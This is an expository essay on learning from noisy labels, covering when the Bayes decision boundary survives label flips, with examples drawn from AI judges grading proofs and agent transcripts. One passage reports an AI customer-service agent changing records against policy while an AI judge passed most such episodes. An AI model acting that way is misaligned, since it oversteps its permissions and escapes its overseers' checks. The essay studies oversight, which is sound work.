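# Identifying the Bayes decision boundary from noisy labels without identifying the true label probabilities

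## What do noisy labels tell us about the true ones?

Label noise is error in the labels used to train a classifier, which is a rule that sorts inputs into classes such as "correct" and "incorrect". People usually build a classifier by fitting it to examples that are already labelled. Some of those labels may be wrong because a clerk mistyped a code, an expert could not tell which class was right, or an algorithm made a mistake. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) traces the study of the problem to a 1966 paper by Lachenbruch. Later work found that, under certain kinds of error, the most probable true label for every input can be recovered from the noisy labels even when its probability cannot.

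In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges mark 5,062 AI-written mathematical proofs as correct or incorrect. Most of the judges were former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in a national selection for it. They marked 43% of the proofs as correct. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability p, then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p ≈ 5%.

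The 5% figure assumes that judges make errors at the same rate on sound and flawed proofs. But Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked a flaw, which can happen only when the proof is flawed. Suppose instead that judges never reject a sound proof and miss a fraction m of the flawed ones. If the doubly graded proofs resemble the rest, the same pass rate and agreement rate give m ≈ 8.4%, and the estimated share of correct proofs falls from about 42% to about 38%. Both accounts fit the two rates exactly.

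### Two labels, two probabilities

The input X might be a proof, a patient's test results, or the transcript of an AI agent at work. The clean label Y is the true answer, and the noisy label Ỹ is what the labeller wrote down. Both labels are either 1 or 0. The clean posterior η(x) is the probability that Y = 1 given X = x, and the noisy posterior η̃(x) is the probability that Ỹ = 1 given X = x.

Predicting 1 at x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting 0 is wrong with probability η(x), so someone who knew η would do best to predict 1 when η(x) exceeds 1/2 and 0 otherwise. This rule, called the Bayes classifier, minimises the 0-1 risk, which is the probability that a classifier's prediction differs from the clean label. Even the Bayes classifier sometimes errs where η lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it is fairer to judge any other classifier by its excess risk, which is its 0-1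 risk minus that of the Bayes classifier. Each input on which the two disagree adds |2η(x) − 1| to the excess risk, weighted by how often the input occurs. Before weighting, the worse prediction adds 0.4 when η(x) = 0.7 but only 0.02 when η(x) = 0.51.

The level set for a value t is the set of inputs whose posterior equals t. The decision boundary, where the Bayes classifier's prediction changes, is the level set for t = 1/2.

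A confidence score is calibrated if, among the cases with score p, a fraction p turn out true. The clean and noisy posteriors are each calibrated for their own labels. So a model that learns the noisy posterior exactly will pass any calibration test that uses noisy labels, even if its confidence is miscalibrated for the clean ones.

### Doubt about the case and error by the labeller

A posterior of 0.7 can arise in two ways. Among patients with identical test results, 70% may have the disease and 30% may not. Even a flawless labeller would then produce both 1s and 0s, because the test results do not determine who has the disease. Alternatively, all of these patients may have the disease, and the labeller may record it wrongly 30% of the time. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, use "noise" only for the uncertainty that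 labelling adds, and allow the clean label to be uncertain even before labelling adds any.

How much of the doubt comes from uncertainty about the true label, and how much from labeller error, depends on what x records. The full text of a proof settles whether the proof is valid (leaving aside disagreements over how large a gap a grader should forgive), so if x is the full text, η(x) is 0 or 1 and all the remaining doubt comes from the labellers. If x records only the topic, the length and the name of the model that wrote the proof, η(x) can be anywhere from 0 to 1, because valid and flawed proofs can share those features. More information about the case reduces uncertainty about the true label, and a better labeller reduces labelling error, but the noisy posterior combines both sources of doubt into a single number.

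### How flips change the posterior

Let ρ1(x) be the probability that the labeller writes 0 at input x when the truth is 1, and ρ0(x) the probability that the labeller writes 1 when the truth is 0. These are the flip rates. A noisy 1 can come about by two routes. The truth is 1, with probability η(x), and the labeller leaves it alone, with probability 1 − ρ1(x); or the truth is 0, with probability 1 − η(x), and the labeller flips it, with probability ρ0(x). Adding the two routes gives

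η̃(x) = (1 − ρ1(x)) η(x) + ρ0(x) (1 − η(x)).

Menon and colleagues also give the inverse, for anyone who knows the flip rates:

η(x) = (η̃(x) − ρ0(x)) / (1 − ρ1(x) − ρ0(x)).

The inverse requires ρ1(x) + ρ0(x) to be less than 1. If the sum equals 1, the noisy posterior equals ρ0(x) whatever the true posterior is, so the noisy label gives no information about the true one.

In practice, flip rates can differ greatly between the two classes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tests language models that read the transcript of a customer-service agent and pass or fail the agent's work. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent had changed a customer's records against policy, and the main AI judge passed at least 10 of them. A judge built on a stronger model caught all 11 once it had the policy document, but it then failed most of the correct episodes too. Suppose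 a judge passes 40% of failed episodes and fails 2% of successful ones. For a kind of episode that succeeds 70% of the time, the noisy posterior probability of success is 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.806. A model trained on unlimited verdicts from this judge would therefore put the chance of success at 81% instead of 70%.

### One equation, three unknowns

With one label per input, unlimited noisy data determine only how often each input x occurs and the value of η̃(x). At each input, the learner therefore has one equation in three unknowns, η(x), ρ1(x) and ρ0(x).

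Identifiability is the standard way to express what this leaves open. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) assumes the learner knows the exact joint distribution of inputs and noisy labels, then considers every joint distribution of inputs, clean labels and noisy labels that is consistent with it and meets the stated assumptions. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value under all of them.

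Without assumptions about the flip rates, the clean posterior fails this test completely, because any noisy posterior η̃ strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with every clean posterior v from 0 to 1. In the agent example, the noisy posterior of 0.806 could come from a clean posterior of 0.806 if the labeller makes no errors, from 0.30 if the labeller passes every success and also 72% of failures, or from 0.95 if the labeller catches every failure but wrongly rejects 15% of successes. To reach η̃ from a smaller v, set ρ1 = 0 and ρ0 = (η̃ − v)/(1 − v); to reach it from a larger v, set ρ0 = 0 and ρ1 = 1 − η̃/v. The two flip rates always sum to less than 1, so requiring the labels to carry some information does not rule out any value of v. The noisy posterior therefore does not determine even which clean label is more probable.

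The gap between unknowns and equations grows with the number of classes. *Approximating Instance-Dependent Noise via Instance-Confidence Embedding* (2021) points out that with K classes, unrestricted noise needs a K × K matrix of flip probabilities at every input. Each row sums to 1, so the matrix has K(K − 1) free entries. The clean posterior adds K − 1 more, which makes K² − 1 unknowns against K − 1 equations. For ten classes, that is 99 unknowns and 9 equations.

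Collecting several noisy labels for each input can make the problem identifiable. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) models an input's labels as draws from a mixture with one component for each clean class, and finds that the problem becomes identifiable once each input has at least 2K − 1 noisy labels, where K is the number of classes. Two classes therefore require three labels. The Open Proof Corpus has one or two per proof, which is why two accounts of the judges' errors could fit it equally well. The labels' errors must also be independent, and they may not be if the same labeller is asked again. Im's AI judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of episodes when it read them twice, so most of its mistakes would recur.

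### Kinds of label noise

The other option is to assume something about the flip rates. The usual assumptions can be roughly ordered by generality, and most have several names in the literature.

| Noise model | Flip rates | Noisy posterior | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ρ1(x) = ρ0(x) = ρ | (1 − 2ρ)η(x) + ρ | symmetric noise, random classification noise |
| Class-conditional | two constants, ρ1 and ρ0 | (1 − ρ1 − ρ0)η(x) + ρ0 | class-dependent noise |
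| Instance-only | ρ1(x) = ρ0(x) = ρ(x) | (1 − 2ρ(x))η(x) + ρ(x) | instance-dependent noise; Massart noise if a bound below 1/2 holds everywhere |
| Posterior-dependent | functions of η(x) | a function of η(x) alone | probabilistically transformed noise, with added conditions |
| Input- and label-dependent | ρ1(x) and ρ0(x), unrestricted | the general formula | instance- and label-dependent noise |

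Constant noise is a coin toss that ignores both the input and the truth. The 5% estimate for the proof judges assumes it.

Class-conditional noise, the simplest form of label-dependent noise, lets the flip rate differ between true 1s and true 0s. It suits labellers who miss faults more often than they invent them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. Treated as label noise, these results give flip rates of 56% for errors and 10% for correct outputs. The model permits a rate above one half because the usual condition is only that the two rates sum to less than 1, as Diochnos (2026) notes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*.

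Under this model, the clean posterior is not identifiable even though all inputs share the same two unknown noise rates. If η̃ runs from 0.2 to 0.9 across the inputs, the labels may be perfect, or ρ0 may be 0.2 and ρ1 0.1, with a clean posterior that runs from 0 to 1. An input with a noisy posterior of 0.8 then has a clean posterior of 0.8 in the first case and about 0.86 in the second. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for multiple classes, where neither the noise rates nor the distribution of inputs within each class is identifiable without further structural assumptions.

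Under instance-only noise, some inputs can be harder to label than others, but the flip rate at a given input is the same for both true labels. The decision boundary therefore stays in place as long as the flip rate is below one half at every input. Instance-only and class-conditional noise overlap only when the flip rate is constant. Neither contains the other, so the table does not list the noise models in strict order of generality.

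Under posterior-dependent noise, the flip rate for each true label can be any function of η(x). Constant and class-conditional noise are special cases. Menon and colleagues study a version in which errors are most frequent where η(x) is close to 1/2, on the reasonable assumption that annotators make more mistakes on intrinsically unclear cases. They also acknowledge that where the true label is certain, η(x) is 0 or 1, so every true 0 must have the same flip rate. If x is the full text of a proof, this implies that judges miss a subtle gap as often as a blatant error, which is implausible.

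The fully general model drops all these restrictions. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove a lower bound on the worst-case excess risk that is proportional to the average noise rate and does not shrink with more data. Learning from noisy samples is therefore impossible without some clean samples or strong assumptions. The model still excludes adversaries who choose each label based on earlier ones. Diochnos treats that case separately, as malicious classification noise.

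### Learning from weaker judges

The question matters more as more AI systems learn from judges who cannot fully check them. Scalable oversight seeks ways to supervise AI on work that is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check unaided. *Confirmation bias* (2025), for instance, reports experiments in which human judges see answers from an AI that is usually right. Weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues studied in 2023, means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that it will surpass that supervisor. *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes the strong model's advantage to its better internal representations. Label noise suggests another mechanism. If the weak supervisor errs at random on 5% of labels and every true answer is certain, a student that learns η̃ exactly and gives the more probable label makes no errors, though its confidence never rises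 above 95%. If the supervisor always makes the same mistake on the same input, a student that fits the labels perfectly copies the mistake. *Trust Functions* (2026) therefore tries to estimate, before training, which of the weak supervisor's labels to trust.

Anyone who relies on noisy labels needs to know under which kinds of labelling error the most probable noisy label is also the most probable clean one. When the two match, is knowing that label enough for an overseer who also has to know when to doubt it?

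## Why does the best decision survive when fewer than half the labels are flipped?

Suppose 100 patients have identical test results and 70 of them have a certain disease. A labeller gets the diagnosis wrong for 20% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones. The labeller therefore records 14 of the 70 sick patients as healthy and 6 of the 30 healthy patients as sick, which gives 62 "sick" labels and 38 "healthy" labels. The errors reduce the lead of "sick" over "healthy" from 40 patients to 24, but "sick" is still the more common label, so a classifier that predicts the more common label still gives the best answer.

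### The margin shrinks but keeps its sign

The labeller in this example produces instance-only noise: at any given input, both true labels have the same flip rate ρ(x). The noisy posterior is then (1 − 2ρ(x))η(x) + ρ(x). Subtracting 1/2 gives

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ(x)) (η(x) − 1/2).

If ρ(x) is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2ρ(x) is positive, so the clean and noisy margins have the same sign. For the patients, the factor is 0.6, which shrinks a margin of 0.20 to 0.12. Menon and colleagues derive this identity and conclude that the Bayes classifier is the same for clean and noisy labels. A learner who knows the noisy posterior can therefore find the best decision at every input without knowing the flip rates.

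We can also explain the 1/2 threshold by treating label flips as coin tosses. Flipping a label with probability ρ < 1/2 has the same effect as replacing it, with probability 2ρ, by the toss of a fair coin, since the coin contradicts the true label half the time. The noisy posterior is therefore a weighted average of the clean posterior and 1/2, so it stays on the same side of 1/2 as the clean posterior.

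Where η(x) is exactly 1/2, η̃(x) is too, so the decision boundary does not move. Cannings and colleagues exclude these inputs from their more general theorem because both answers are equally good there. That theorem includes equal flip rates below one half as a special case. Awasthi and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, had already noted that the noise leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged when the input fully determines the true label and a linear boundary separates the two classes. Menon and colleagues removed both restrictions.

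The argument requires the two flip rates to be equal. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* proves that if the rates are unknown and may differ from each other, the Bayes classifier is generally not identifiable, even when neither rate varies with the input.

### Every other threshold moves

Many decisions call for a threshold other than 1/2. If accepting a flawed proof costs nine times as much as rejecting a sound one, a grader should accept only when the probability that the proof is sound exceeds 0.9. To translate a threshold t into noisy terms, start from η(x) > t, multiply both sides by 1 − 2ρ(x) and add ρ(x). This gives Menon and colleagues' Proposition 5:

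η(x) > t exactly when η̃(x) > t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t).

The flip rate drops out of the cutoff only if 1 − 2t = 0, that is, if t = 1/2. For t = 0.9, the correct cutoff on the noisy posterior is 0.9 − 0.8ρ(x), which is 0.86 for a proof the labeller misjudges 5% of the time and 0.58 for one the labeller misjudges 40% of the time. A noisy posterior of 0.7 is therefore too low to accept the first proof but high enough to accept the second. Inputs with η(x) = 1/2 all keep a noisy posterior of 1/2, while those with η(x) = 0.9 can have different noisy posteriors between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on their flip rates.

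A grader who ignores the noise and applies the 0.9 threshold to the noisy posterior can err only by rejecting proofs that should be accepted. The noisy posterior lies between 1/2 and the clean one, so whenever it exceeds 0.9, the clean posterior does too. If the labeller errs at least 10% of the time on every proof, no noisy posterior can exceed 0.9, and the grader rejects every proof.

### One noisy posterior, many clean ones

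It is easy to show by construction that instance-only noise leaves the clean posterior unidentified. A noisy posterior of 0.7 could arise in any of these ways:

| Clean posterior η | Flip rate ρ | Noisy posterior (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 = 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 = 0.7 |

More generally, take any noisy posterior η̃ above 1/2 and any value v from η̃ up to 1. Setting

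ρ = (v − η̃) / (2v − 1)

makes v the clean posterior. This flip rate is never negative, because v is at least η̃, and it is below 1/2 because η̃ is above 1/2. So every v in the range meets all the assumptions. No smaller v does, since noise below one half can only shrink the margin. When η̃ is below 1/2, the same argument gives every value from 0 up to η̃.

These choices are independent across inputs, so the clean posterior is undetermined at almost every point even when η̃ is known exactly. The exceptions are inputs with η̃(x) equal to 0, 1/2 or 1, where the clean posterior must equal η̃(x).

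The noisy posterior may understate the probability of the more likely clean answer, but it never overstates it. The shortfall is 2ρ(x)|η(x) − 1/2|, so for a given flip rate it grows as the clean answer becomes more certain. At a flip rate of 20%, an answer that is 60% likely appears 56% likely, and an answer that is certain appears 80% likely.

Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, prove a related result for noise in general. A model that fits unlimited noisy labels ideally, with no correction for the noise, learns the noisy posterior. It loses accuracy only on inputs where the noise changes the most likely label, and its confidence is miscalibrated for the clean labels. Instance-only noise below one half never changes the most likely label, so it harms the model's calibration but not its accuracy.

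Confidence is understated by different amounts on different inputs, so an overseer cannot tell whether low confidence reflects real doubt about the case or errors by the labeller.

The one-sided bound for each input also does not give a one-sided bound on the overall share of 1s. Suppose half of all inputs have a noisy posterior of 0.7 and the other half 0.3, so 50% of the noisy labels are 1s. The clean posteriors may be anywhere from 0.7 to 1 in the first half and from 0 to 0.3 in the second, so the true share of 1s could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

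A second label for each case can resolve the ambiguity if the labeller's errors are independent. As with the judges of the Open Proof Corpus, two labels for the same case then agree with probability (1 − ρ)² + ρ², whatever the clean posterior is. With enough doubly labelled cases at an input x, we can estimate ρ(x) from the agreement rate and then calculate η(x). Under the three explanations of 0.7 in the table, the labels would agree 100%, 62.5% and 58% of the time.

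Two labels suffice only because the flip rates are equal. If the rates may differ, it takes three, as Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) also prove in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*. In one of their examples with unequal rates, 70% of the true labels are 1, and the labeller flips 10% of the 1s and 23.3% of the 0s. The errors cancel out, so the noisy and clean posteriors are both 0.7.

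### What a cap on the flip rate adds

Someone who knows that the flip rate at x is at most r, with r below 1/2, can narrow the range. The noise has multiplied the clean margin by at least 1 − 2r, so the clean margin is at most the noisy margin divided by 1 − 2r. For η̃(x) above 1/2,

η̃(x) ≤ η(x) ≤ min{1, 1/2 + (η̃(x) − 1/2)/(1 − 2r)}.

With a noisy posterior of 0.7, capping the flip rate at 5% limits the clean posterior to between 0.70 and 0.72. A cap of 10% limits it to between 0.70 and 0.75, and a cap of 20% to between 0.70 and 0.83. A cap of 30% or more adds nothing, because a noisy posterior of 0.7 already implies a flip rate of at most 30%. A cap below 30% requires other evidence, such as repeated labels or a check against trusted ones.

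Economists have derived similar bounds for other kinds of errors. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, assume only that a record is wrong with probability at most λ. The true probability of any event then lies within λ of the observed probability, and no narrower interval is valid without further information. Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, works directly with the misclassification probabilities of discrete variables.

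Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, apply this approach to language models used as labellers. They bound the share of items that are truly positive, using yes-or-no reports from several models whose errors may be related in any way. If nothing limits the errors, the share can be anything from 0 to 1. Assuming that truly positive items draw at least as many positive reports as negative ones does not narrow this range, because reports unrelated to the truth can satisfy that assumption. If a labeller recognises at least a fraction a of the true 1s and at least a fraction b of the true 0s, and a fraction w of its reports are positive, then the true share is at least (w + b − 1)/b and at most w/a, cut off at 0 and 1.

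The same algebra applies at a single input, which makes it possible to compare the assumptions. For a noisy posterior of 0.7:

| What is known about errors at this input | Possible clean posteriors |
|---|---|
| Equal flip rates below 50% | 0.70 to 1 |
| Equal flip rates of at most 20% | 0.70 to 0.83 |
| Flip rates of at most 20% that may differ (Chen and colleagues) | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| Overall error probability of at most 20% (Horowitz and Manski) | 0.50 to 0.90 |

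The bound is one-sided because the flip rates are equal. If they differ, even a labeller who errs at most 20% of the time can make an answer look more certain than it is.

### Balanced error and the F-score

Some measures of performance depend on thresholds other than 1/2, and noise can then lead us to choose the wrong classifier. Suppose an overseer wants to predict which tasks an AI agent will fail, using only whether each task is short or long. Short and long tasks are equally common. The labeller judges every short task correctly but mislabels 40% of the successes and 40% of the failures on long tasks.

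| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of failure | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Flip rate | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Noisy probability of failure | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

All the failure probabilities are below 1/2, so the Bayes classifier predicts success for every task, whether it learns from clean or noisy labels. These predictions correctly give the most likely outcome for each task, but they don't help find failures.

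The overseer might therefore use balanced error, the average of the error rates on true failures and true successes. This measure gives both classes equal total weight, so the best rule flags a task when its probability of failure exceeds the overall failure rate. With clean labels, the overseer would flag the short tasks, whose failure probability of 0.30 exceeds the overall rate of 0.20. With noisy labels, the overseer would flag the long tasks instead, because the overall rate becomes 0.36, and the probability of a failure label is 0.42 for long tasks and 0.30 for short ones. Flagging the short tasks gives a balanced error of 34%, while flagging the long tasks gives 66%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

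Menon and colleagues remark that this failure is a little surprising, because class-conditional noise doesn't change the best rule for balanced error. That noise applies the same linear change to every posterior and to the overall rate, so posteriors above the overall rate stay above it. Under instance-only noise, the change to the posterior varies from input to input.

The F1 score, a common measure when one class is rare, has the same weakness. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are true 1s) and recall (the share of true 1s that the classifier flags). Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) show in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that for calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest achievable F1 score. An F1 score is at most 1, so this threshold is below 1/2 unless perfect classification is possible.

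For the agent's tasks, the overseer achieves the highest F1 score on clean labels, 0.43, by flagging only the short tasks. On noisy labels, flagging every task appears best, with an F1 score of 0.53, but its F1 score on clean labels is 0.33.

The overseer could fix this by using a few trusted labels to choose a better cutoff, but only if the noisy posterior still ranks the inputs usefully. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that puts inputs in the same order as their true probabilities is good enough for the F-score, given the right cutoff. But the noisy posterior ranks long tasks above short ones, so no cutoff on it would flag the short tasks alone.

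### Ranking

Rankings can reverse even when every decision is correct. Suppose two answers are both probably right, and the labeller finds one much harder to judge:

| | Clean posterior | Flip rate | Noisy posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to judge | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.40 = 0.59 |
| Easy to judge | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.05 = 0.635 |

A learner correctly accepts both answers. But if an overseer has time to check only one and picks the one with the lower noisy posterior, they will check the answer with a 5% chance of being wrong and skip the one with a 35% chance. The first answer's clean margin is three times the second's (0.45 against 0.15), but the noise shrinks it 4.5 times as much.

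Such reversals can happen only between inputs on the same side of the decision boundary. An input whose clean posterior is above 1/2 always has a higher noisy posterior than one whose clean posterior is below 1/2.

The reversals matter for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen true 1 above a randomly chosen true 0. Ranking inputs by their clean posterior maximises AUC, but with noisy labels the best score ranks them by the noisy posterior instead. Menon and colleagues give an example in which the flip rate is half the clean posterior, so that ρ = η/2 and η̃ = η(3/2 − η). As the clean posterior rises from 0 to 0.75, the noisy one rises to about 0.56. It then falls towards 0.5 as the clean posterior approaches 1, so the inputs most certain to be 1 rank below moderately likely ones. Some narrower kinds of noise preserve the ranking, including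 some in which labellers err most on the least clear cases.

### Flip rates of one half and above

If ρ(x) = 1/2, the factor 1 − 2ρ(x) is zero and the noisy posterior is 1/2 whatever the true posterior is. Collecting more labels at that input does not help, so a learner can find the best decision there only through assumptions that connect the input to others. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) allows flip rates up to and including 1/2, in a setting where the true label is determined by which side of a flat boundary the input falls on. If labels at other inputs locate the boundary, they also determine the true label at inputs where ρ(x) = 1/2.

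If ρ(x) is above 1/2, the factor is negative and the most likely noisy label is the wrong one. For example, if the true label at an input is certainly 1 and the labeller is wrong 70% of the time, the noisy posterior is 0.3, so the learner predicts 0. More data won't correct this error, because it only brings the learner's estimate closer to 0.3.

Noisy labels alone cannot show whether the flip rate is above or below 1/2. Replacing the true label probability η with 1 − η and the flip rate ρ with 1 − ρ leaves the noisy posterior unchanged. For example, a noisy posterior of 0.7 could come from a true label of 1 that the labeller gets wrong 30% of the time, or from a true label of 0 that the labeller gets wrong 70% of the time. Repeated labels do not remove this ambiguity, because labellers who are usually wrong agree with one another as often as labellers who are usually right. This is why Liu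 and colleagues' result for three labels holds only up to a swap of the label names. The assumption that labellers are right more often than not needs other evidence.

### Why a low average flip rate is not enough

The flip rate has to be below one half at each input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) similarly requires noisy labels to be informative at every input, not just to agree with the truth on average. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) finds that estimates of the clean posterior depend on how the noise is distributed among inputs as well as on its overall level.

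Two labellers answer questions whose true answers are certain. The first errs 45% of the time on every question. The second is always right on 90% of the questions and errs 60% of the time on the other 10%, so its average error rate is only 6%. With unlimited data, a student of either labeller learns to give that labeller's more common answer to each question. The first labeller's student therefore answers every question correctly, but the second's gets 10% of them wrong. The second student errs more often than its labeller because it is always wrong on that 10%, while the labeller is right on them 40% of the time.

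Label errors do the most damage when the flip rate is just over one half on as many inputs as the average allows. An average flip rate of 5% can then reverse the best decision on nearly 10% of inputs. This is one way to understand why Im and Grigas find that the unavoidable excess risk grows in proportion to the average noise rate when nothing restricts where the errors fall.

The flip rate also depends on how the input x is described. If x is the full text of a transcript and a judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, the flip rate at each x is either 0 or 1, so a student trained on those verdicts copies the judge's mistakes.

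A coarser description pools many cases, which can bring the flip rate below one half but may also make it differ between the two true labels. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case. The first always has true label 1, and the labeller flips it 40% of the time. The second has true label 1 only 20% of the time, and the labeller never flips it. The noisy posteriors are 0.6 and 0.2, so a learner that can distinguish the two kinds correctly answers 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A learner that can't distinguish them must give one answer for both. The pooled clean posterior is 0.6, so the best answer is 1, but the learner answers 0 because the pooled noisy posterior is 0.4.

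Menon and colleagues point out a similar problem for learners limited to certain rules, such as straight-line boundaries. Under instance-only noise, the penalty for a wrong decision at x shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ(x). This makes no difference to a learner that can decide each input separately. But a learner that has to accept errors on some inputs to get others right will accept too many on the noisy ones. The problem disappears if one of the available rules makes no mistakes on clean labels, because the learner then doesn't have to accept any errors.

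In the pooled example, the labeller flips one third of the true 1s and none of the true 0s. Both rates are below one half, but they are no longer equal, and the most likely answer has changed.

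## When does a flip rate below one half fail to protect the best decision?

Flip rates below one half guarantee the best decision only when they are equal. Take 100 patients with identical test results, 60 of whom are sick. The labeller records 40% of the sick patients as healthy and 10% of the healthy patients as sick. These errors remove 24 "sick" labels and add 4, which leaves 40 "sick" labels and 60 "healthy" ones. In symbols, η = 0.6, ρ1 = 0.4 and ρ0 = 0.1 give

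η̃ = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.40.

The labeller is usually right about both kinds of patient, yet a classifier that predicts the more common label now gives the worse answer.

### How large a difference the margin can absorb

Rearranging the general formula for the noisy posterior shows what went wrong:

2η̃ − 1 = (2η − 1)(1 − ρ0 − ρ1) − (ρ1 − ρ0).

The quantity 2η − 1 is the lead of true 1s over true 0s, as a share of all cases at the input. Noise shrinks this lead, as it does when the two flip rates are equal, and then subtracts the difference between the rates. For the patients, the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, and subtracting the difference of 0.3 leaves a deficit of 0.2.

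Cannings and colleagues state the exact condition in their Theorem 1. Where the two rates sum to less than 1 and η is not exactly 1/2, the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers agree if and only if

(ρ1 − ρ0) / ((2η − 1)(1 − ρ0 − ρ1)) < 1.

For the best decision to survive, the extra flipping in the likelier class must be smaller than the lead that class still has after the noise shrinks it. For the patients, the extra flipping is 0.3 and the remaining lead is 0.1, so the flipping is three times too large and the condition fails.

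The ratio is negative when the labeller flips the less likely class more often. This difference in flip rates never changes the decision, but it can inflate confidence. For example, if the labeller flips 10% of the sick patients and 40% of the healthy ones, a true posterior of 0.60 for being sick becomes a noisy posterior of 0.70.

The condition is strictest where η is close to 1/2 or the two rates sum to nearly 1, because the shrunken lead is then small. At η = 0.51, a labeller who flips 11% of true 1s and 9% of true 0s already changes which label is more likely, since η̃ is 0.498. That mistake does little harm because the two classes are almost equally likely there.

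### Inputs that settle the answer

If every case at an input is a true 1, then η = 1 and the noisy posterior is 1 − ρ1. ρ0 has no effect because there are no true 0s to flip. If every case is a true 0, the noisy posterior is ρ0. So when the input always determines the true label, each flip rate only has to be below one half to protect the best decision, however much the two rates differ.

Suppose the learner sees the full text of each proof, and a judge misses a flaw 45% of the time and rejects a sound proof 1% of the time. If those rates hold for each individual proof, the judge's more common verdict on each proof is right.

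Requiring only that the flip rates sum to less than 1 is not enough to protect the best decision. The EduPanel experts meet this weaker requirement, but if they missed each planted error at their overall rate of 56%, their most common verdict on every faulty output would be "correct", and a learner would approve everything.

### Where the boundary moves

Under class-conditional noise, ρ1 and ρ0 are the same at every input, so the whole boundary moves to a single new level set. Setting η̃ = 1/2 in the general formula and solving for η gives

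t = (1/2 − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

A classifier that learns from the noisy labels predicts 1 only where η exceeds t. With ρ1 = 0.4 and ρ0 = 0.1, t is 0.8, so the classifier calls patients sick only when their true probability of being sick is above 80%. It gives the wrong answer for every group of patients whose true probability is between 50% and 80%.

To undo the shift, the learner can keep the noisy posterior and change the cutoff. An input with η = 1/2 has a noisy posterior of

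c = (1 − ρ1 + ρ0) / 2,

so predicting 1 where η̃ exceeds c recovers the Bayes classifier. For the labeller above, c is 0.35, and the patients' noisy posterior of 0.40 lies on the correct side of it. The formula contains only the difference between the rates. A learner who knows that true 1s are flipped 30 percentage points more often than true 0s can place the boundary without knowing either rate, although recovering η itself takes both.

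Even this difference can be hard to obtain. The Open Proof Corpus fits two accounts equally well: judges have a 5% error rate on all proofs, or they only miss flaws. The correct cutoff is 0.5 under the first account and 0.542 under the second. Suppose x records only a proof's topic, length and source, and the judges pass 52% of the proofs with a particular x. The probability that such a proof is sound is 52.2% under the first account and 47.6% under the second, so the best answer changes from "sound" to "flawed".

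### Placing the boundary without the noise rates

The impossibility result in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* holds even when the learner knows how common each true class is.

For example, suppose 20% of the true labels and 26% of the noisy labels are 1s. The labeller may have flipped 10% of each class, or 30% of true 1s and 15% of true 0s. Both pairs of flip rates give the 26%, and both are possible if every noisy posterior lies between 0.15 and 0.70. But the cutoff is 0.5 with the first pair and 0.425 with the second, so an input with a noisy posterior of 0.45 is probably a 0 in the first case (η ≈ 0.44) and probably a 1 in the second (η ≈ 0.55).

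The only exception is a problem with two equally common classes. The average of η over all inputs is then 1/2. Under class-conditional noise, η̃ is a linear function of η, so the average of η̃, which is the share of noisy 1s, equals the value of η̃ at η = 1/2. The share of noisy 1s is therefore the correct cutoff for η̃, whatever the flip rates are. This agrees with the result that class-conditional noise preserves the best rule for balanced error, since balanced error and ordinary error are the same when the classes are equally common.

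The paper uses the exception by weighting each training example by the overall share of the opposite noisy label. If the labeller with rates of 0.4 and 0.1 labels a balanced population, 35% of the labels are "sick", so each "sick" label gets a weight of 0.65 and each "healthy" label 0.35. For the group with 40 "sick" labels and 60 "healthy" ones, the weighted totals are 26 and 21, so the prediction is "sick". In a simulation with balanced classes and 2,500 training examples, this method matched a classifier trained on the true labels. When only 35% of the true labels were 1s, a gap remained between the two even with large samples.

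A learner cannot confirm from noisy labels that the classes are balanced. That information has to come from another source, and it is one more substitute for knowing the noise rates.

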